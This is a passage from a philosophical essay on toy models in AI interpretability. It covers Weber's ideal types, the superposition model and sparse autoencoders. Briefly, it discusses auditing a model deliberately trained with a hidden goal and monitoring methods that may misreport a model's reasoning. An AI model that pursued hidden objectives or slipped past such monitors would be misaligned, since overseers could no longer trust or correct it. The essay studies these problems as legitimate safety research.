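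Nguyen (2019) argues in *It's not a game* that toy models can be as accurate as complex ones, and that they mainly differ by trading precision for generality. On this view, the superposition model might support the claim that networks with sparse features tend to use superposition. That claim is about what networks actually do. It is less precise than a count of one language model's features, but it covers many more networks. It applies to a language model only if that model's features are sparse.

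Páez notes in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that some toy models need not represent their target at all to help people understand theoretical concepts and possible configurations of the target. A model that mainly supplies concepts is close to being a guide for research.

### Ideal types

Max Weber's ideal types, which he discussed in a 1904 essay on objectivity, are a well-known precedent in social science for using deliberately unrealistic constructions to guide research. Wagner and Härpfer (2014), in *On the Very Idea of an Ideal Type*, note that he never explained exactly what an ideal type is, but his examples make the method fairly clear.

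One ideal type is the medieval city economy. A historian constructs it by selecting certain traits of real city economies, exaggerating them and combining them into a consistent picture that no actual city fits, rather than by averaging. The historian can then ask how far a particular city departs from the picture, and in what respects. Weber held that the ideal type guides researchers in forming hypotheses but is not itself a hypothesis. Drysdale, in *How are Social-Scientific Concepts Formed?*, considers this distinction central to Weber's theory, in which a concept is a means of reaching an explanation and only the explanation can be false.

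Weber thought nobody could decide in advance whether an ideal type would be fruitful or merely a game. The only test was whether it helped reveal how real events were connected. He also warned historians not to mistake an ideal type for reality or force the evidence to fit it. Because an ideal type reflects what interests the researcher, several ideal types of the same thing, such as capitalist culture, can be legitimate.

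Elhage and colleagues imagined a larger network with one neuron for every feature. This network works much like an ideal type, because researchers can describe a language model by how it differs from the imagined network. For example, one definition of interference weights compares each connection with its value in such a network. Researchers could measure the same weights without the concept of the larger network, but they would have less reason to separate the useful connections from the accidental ones.

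Researchers can also use the superposition model to decide what to measure. Elhage and colleagues wrote that, if one takes the toy models seriously, the most important things to know about a real network are how sparse its features are and how much they differ in importance. They suggested training networks of different sizes, or with different amounts of regularisation, and inferring these quantities from the loss and how often neurons are active. They also asked whether a statistical test for superposition was possible. Someone who doubts that language models use superposition could pursue all of these questions.

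A guide of this kind also changes which results are surprising. Given the toy model, it would be unexpected for a language model to give every feature its own dimension even though its features were very rare. A researcher who had never seen the toy model might not be surprised.

*Ideal types and scientific theories* credits the philosopher Carl Hempel with connecting Weber's idea to later philosophy of science. Hempel also criticised the idea, objecting that a concept without instances explains nothing by itself. To use an ideal type in explanations, scientists have to state general claims about it that observations could contradict. No real gas is an ideal gas, for instance, but the ideal gas law predicts how pressure changes with temperature, and a wider theory specifies when real gases come close to obeying it. Hempel thought idealisations in economics usually lacked such a theory. His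 contrast between idealisations with and without one closely resembles the contrast between embedded and autonomous toy models.

The concept of interference partly meets Hempel's demand. Liu, Liu and Gore used the concept to predict that doubling a network's width would roughly halve the part of the loss that comes from overlaps, and measuring the losses of language models could have shown this prediction to be wrong. The concept of an imagined larger network does not meet the demand by itself, because no observation could refute a claim about a network of unspecified size.

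### The path from the superposition model to sparse autoencoders

The search for features in language models is the clearest case of the superposition model guiding research. Elhage and colleagues wanted this search because they hoped researchers might one day show that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. A complete list of the model's features would help by letting researchers check whether it contained circuits for such behaviour.

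Superposition makes it hard to list a network's features, because researchers can't get the list just by going through the neurons. It also makes simpler methods less reliable. For example, a researcher might try to detect deception by comparing a new activation with activations recorded during known cases of deception, but they could be similar only because unrelated features have overlapping directions.

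Elhage and colleagues described three ways to deal with the problem. One was to train networks without superposition. In their toy networks, they could do this by adding λ‖h‖₁ to the loss, the same sparsity penalty as in a sparse autoencoder but applied to the hidden activations h. This penalty is largest for features spread across several neurons. For example, a feature with strength 1 and a direction of length 1 adds 1 to ‖h‖₁ if a single neuron represents it, but 2 if four neurons represent it equally, each with an activation of 1/2.

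The penalty raises the loss, and they expected the increase to be large for language models because many features of text are extremely rare. They guessed, for example, that any given person with only a modest public presence comes up much less than once in a million tokens. A network without superposition might have no room for such features. But they thought that even if the network performed poorly, it could be a useful research tool, because its neurons would provide a ground truth for studying superposition in ordinary networks.

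Another option was to leave the network unchanged and look for an overcomplete set of directions, meaning more directions than there are dimensions. This is a standard mathematical problem called sparse coding. It avoids any damage to the network's performance, but Elhage and colleagues expected several difficulties:

- Researchers would not know how many features to look for.
- The directions would not correspond to visible parts of the network, such as neurons.
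- The calculation would be enormous. For a large language model, it might start with a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens and look for a thousand times as many directions as neurons.
- Training would already have fixed the amount of superposition, whereas in a network trained to avoid it, the cost of interference would help to reduce it.

They also suggested combining the two, by changing how a network trains so that an overcomplete set of directions is easier to find afterwards.

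Researchers use sparse autoencoders to search for an overcomplete set of feature directions, meaning more directions than the activation space has dimensions. Conjecture tested them on data with planted features in 2022, the year "Toy Models of Superposition" appeared, and Anthropic later applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, partly motivated by the toy models. Researchers might have tried this anyway, since sparse coding was an established technique and superposition was an older idea. But the toy networks gave them a reason to do so by showing that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions.

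The warnings were useful too. The calculation turned out to be feasible, but the number of features is still unknown.

### What sparse autoencoders delivered on practical tasks

Interpretable directions are not necessarily useful. In 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind published negative results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests. The team compared classifiers that could use only a few of an autoencoder's entries with the standard method for such tasks, a linear probe trained on all of a layer's activations.

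The linear probes were almost perfect, even on kinds of request that differed from the training examples. Classifiers that used a single entry could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 entries, they did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse than linear probes on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders but still considered them useful for some purposes, such as exploring data.

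Other work from 2025 had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared the two approaches on 113 classification datasets and found no consistent advantage for autoencoders, including when examples were scarce or labels were incorrect. *AxBench* reported that autoencoders were also not competitive for steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations), and that asking the model to behave differently worked better.

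In all of these tasks, the researchers already knew which concept they were interested in, so they could collect labelled examples for a probe or write a suitable prompt. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) argues that autoencoders are more promising when researchers do not know what they will find, since nobody can label examples of a concept they have not thought of.

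*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) provides some evidence for this. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, using autoencoders among other methods, but they could also search the model's training data, so their success does not show that autoencoders were necessary.

Chanin's doubts about some standard autoencoder tests mainly affect comparisons between autoencoders. They do little to weaken the Google DeepMind result, which is based on how accurately classifiers sorted labelled requests.

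Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of features so that researchers could rule out harmful behaviour, including behaviour nobody had anticipated. The practical results are disappointing by that standard, especially the poor performance on unfamiliar requests. The toy model still led to a large research programme, which produced a tool for exploring language models and a better understanding of the tool's limits.

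### Whether a guide to research can be wrong

An instruction such as "look for more directions than dimensions" can be bad even though it is neither true nor false. Researchers may be looking for something that doesn't exist, as they would be if language models had no discrete features. The features may exist but be less useful than something easier to find, such as the direction that a linear probe learns. Worse, the search may produce plausible results whatever the network is like, as it did when autoencoders found interpretable directions even in networks with random weights.

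Researchers can partly judge an instruction about what to look for without making any claim about how language models work. Google DeepMind's comparison required only labelled requests and an error count, and it is good evidence that the autoencoders it tested were a poor choice for that task.

It is much harder to decide what to do next without a claim about the target, because the failure has several possible explanations:

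| Possible reason for the failure | Sensible next step |
|---|---|
| Language models have no discrete features | Stop looking for lists of directions |
| They have such features, but autoencoders miss many of them | Improve the autoencoders |
| Autoencoders find the features, but harmful intent involves too many of them for a few entries to capture | Allow more entries, or study how the features combine |

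The practical result does not distinguish between these explanations. Tests show that autoencoders can miss planted features even when the data contain nothing else, so a failure in a language model does not necessarily mean that the features are absent. The success of linear probes slightly supports one assumption of the superposition model, since it shows that harmful intent can be read from a single direction, although that direction might be a mixture of many features.

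A numerical example shows how much the quality of the autoencoder matters. Suppose a researcher is 70 per cent confident that language models have discrete, sparse features. If the models lack such features, an autoencoder might still have, say, a 10 per cent chance of being useful in practice. If they have them, its chance depends on how well it finds them.

| Chance of practical success if the features exist | Confidence after a success | Confidence after a failure |
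|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 61% |
| 90% | 95% | 21% |

A failure reduces the researcher's confidence from 70 to 61 per cent with the weaker method, but to 21 per cent with the stronger one. The negative results of 2025 are therefore stronger evidence against the autoencoders than against the superposition model, at least until autoencoders reliably recover planted features.

Reutlinger and colleagues mention an argument by Roberto Fumagalli that supports the need for such claims. In his view, autonomous toy models can help scientists build how-actually models only if the scientists add true information about the target. The econophysicists who improved the income model, for instance, knew that real people do not risk all their money in every exchange. For the superposition model, such information would include which features of text occur together and how often.

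The two answers to what toy models are for are thus less opposed than they seem. The superposition model guided the search for features because it gave a how-possibly explanation of polysemantic neurons. Without it, researchers would have had little reason to think an overcomplete set of directions was worth finding. But even if the explanation turns out to be false of language models, researchers can still learn from the search, as long as the search could reveal that the explanation is false.

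### The dispute among researchers

Researchers disagree about how much effort toy models deserve. The Transmitter's essay *Not playing around* argues that toy models remain essential to neuroscience and may even be all the field needs. It cites Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 used models with one to three hidden neurons to show how neural circuits could carry out logical operations, and it gives Anthropic's superposition networks as a recent example.

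The essay in The Transmitter compares very large models with the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story, which is as big as the kingdom it depicts and therefore useless. It mainly criticizes Centaur, a language model with more than 70 billion parameters that researchers use to model human behaviour in simple psychological experiments. Networks with one to four neurons can solve many similar tasks, so the essay questions what a model of Centaur's size adds.

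This argument is stronger for neuroscience than for interpretability. A neuroscientist wants to understand a brain and can choose a smaller model if Centaur is too complicated. An interpretability researcher may want to understand Centaur itself, in which case a network with four neurons cannot replace it as the object of study.

The essay also recommends developing new methods on toy models first, which makes sense in both fields. One group used a network with a single hidden neuron to show that silencing one element at a time can mislead researchers about how a network works. They developed a method for silencing combinations of elements and later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters. Here a toy model improved research on a large network without closely resembling it. The essay concedes that some phenomena appear only at scale, such as the progression from edges to shapes to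 objects across the layers of deep visual networks.

Simon and colleagues also defend simple models, as solvable cases of learning mechanics, their name for a scientific theory of deep learning that they believe is emerging. They compare these cases to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics. One such case is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no non-linear activation function. They also compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

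They set demanding standards for this theory. It should make quantitative predictions that experiments can test, have clearly stated limits, and eventually explain its own assumptions from first principles. If researchers build such a theory, it could turn autonomous toy models into embedded ones by specifying how results change as the simplifications are removed one by one. This is still a hope, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory currently plays little part in everyday deep learning.

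They also expect a theory of realistic networks to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. Very small networks might therefore be exceptions, which would make them weaker evidence about large ones. The pentagons and other regular shapes may be one such exception, since they seem to be specific to networks with few dimensions.

Neel Nanda, who argued for toy language models partly by citing induction heads, has also criticized how some researchers use toy models. In an interview about research methods, he described researchers who form elegant hypotheses in toy models and write detailed proposals, but never check whether the same thing happens in the language models they care about. He called this a crucial mistake because real models are messy.

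In the same interview, Nanda said that researchers who have no idea what is going on find it hard to notice anything surprising. He recommended having several hypotheses, perhaps ideally two, while assuming that all of them are probably wrong. Toy models can be a useful source of such hypotheses. However, he found that his own most productive work came from fairly undirected exploration of a system that confused him, which does not require a toy model.

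Checking a real model can be difficult too. Many studies of language models examine one narrow task, such as indirect object identification. Other circuits may share the same neurons but stay inactive on the chosen prompts, so an explanation that fits those prompts can fail on others. Some researchers therefore sometimes prefer to train a small network on the task alone and study that. They then have no other inputs to account for, and the network's limits as a model of anything else are obvious. But the network may have so much spare capacity that it avoids superposition altogether. Studying it also can't explain why a particular language model behaved strangely, which is often what people want to know.

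After the negative results on autoencoders, Nanda and others at Google DeepMind argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the field should put less effort into completely reverse-engineering networks and more into problems that matter for safety. They proposed that researchers check whether their methods help on a measurable task that stands in for the real problem, and that they try simple methods first, even ones that do not look inside the model.

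This approach has a clear advantage over judging work by how convincing an explanation seems. When a linear probe beats an autoencoder on unfamiliar requests, the result is hard to dispute, and the comparison revealed a weakness that years of finding interpretable directions had not made obvious. It would also discourage researchers from working on a toy model indefinitely without learning whether it applies to language models.

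One critic objects that requiring interpretability to compete with simpler methods on every task mixes two standards, whether researchers have learned how a model works and whether they have improved a score. A method can do either without the other. Under this requirement, the score may become the only standard, and researchers may abandon work that increases understanding but does not yet improve scores.

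The critic's example is a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers admit that they cannot tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the description may include things the activation does not contain. The method might improve a monitoring score without explaining how the monitored model works. It could also fail as a safety measure if it described reasoning that the monitored model had not done.

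This objection identifies a real risk, but it does not show that practical tests are a mistake. Research aimed at understanding also needs some check, and predicting how a model will behave on new inputs can test both understanding and practical usefulness. The harder problem is that the chosen tasks are themselves simplifications. Researchers usually test methods on current models, hoping they will work on later, more capable ones. A method that detects a deliberately planted goal in one model may not detect a goal that arises on its own in another, so external validity is a question for the pragmatic approach too.
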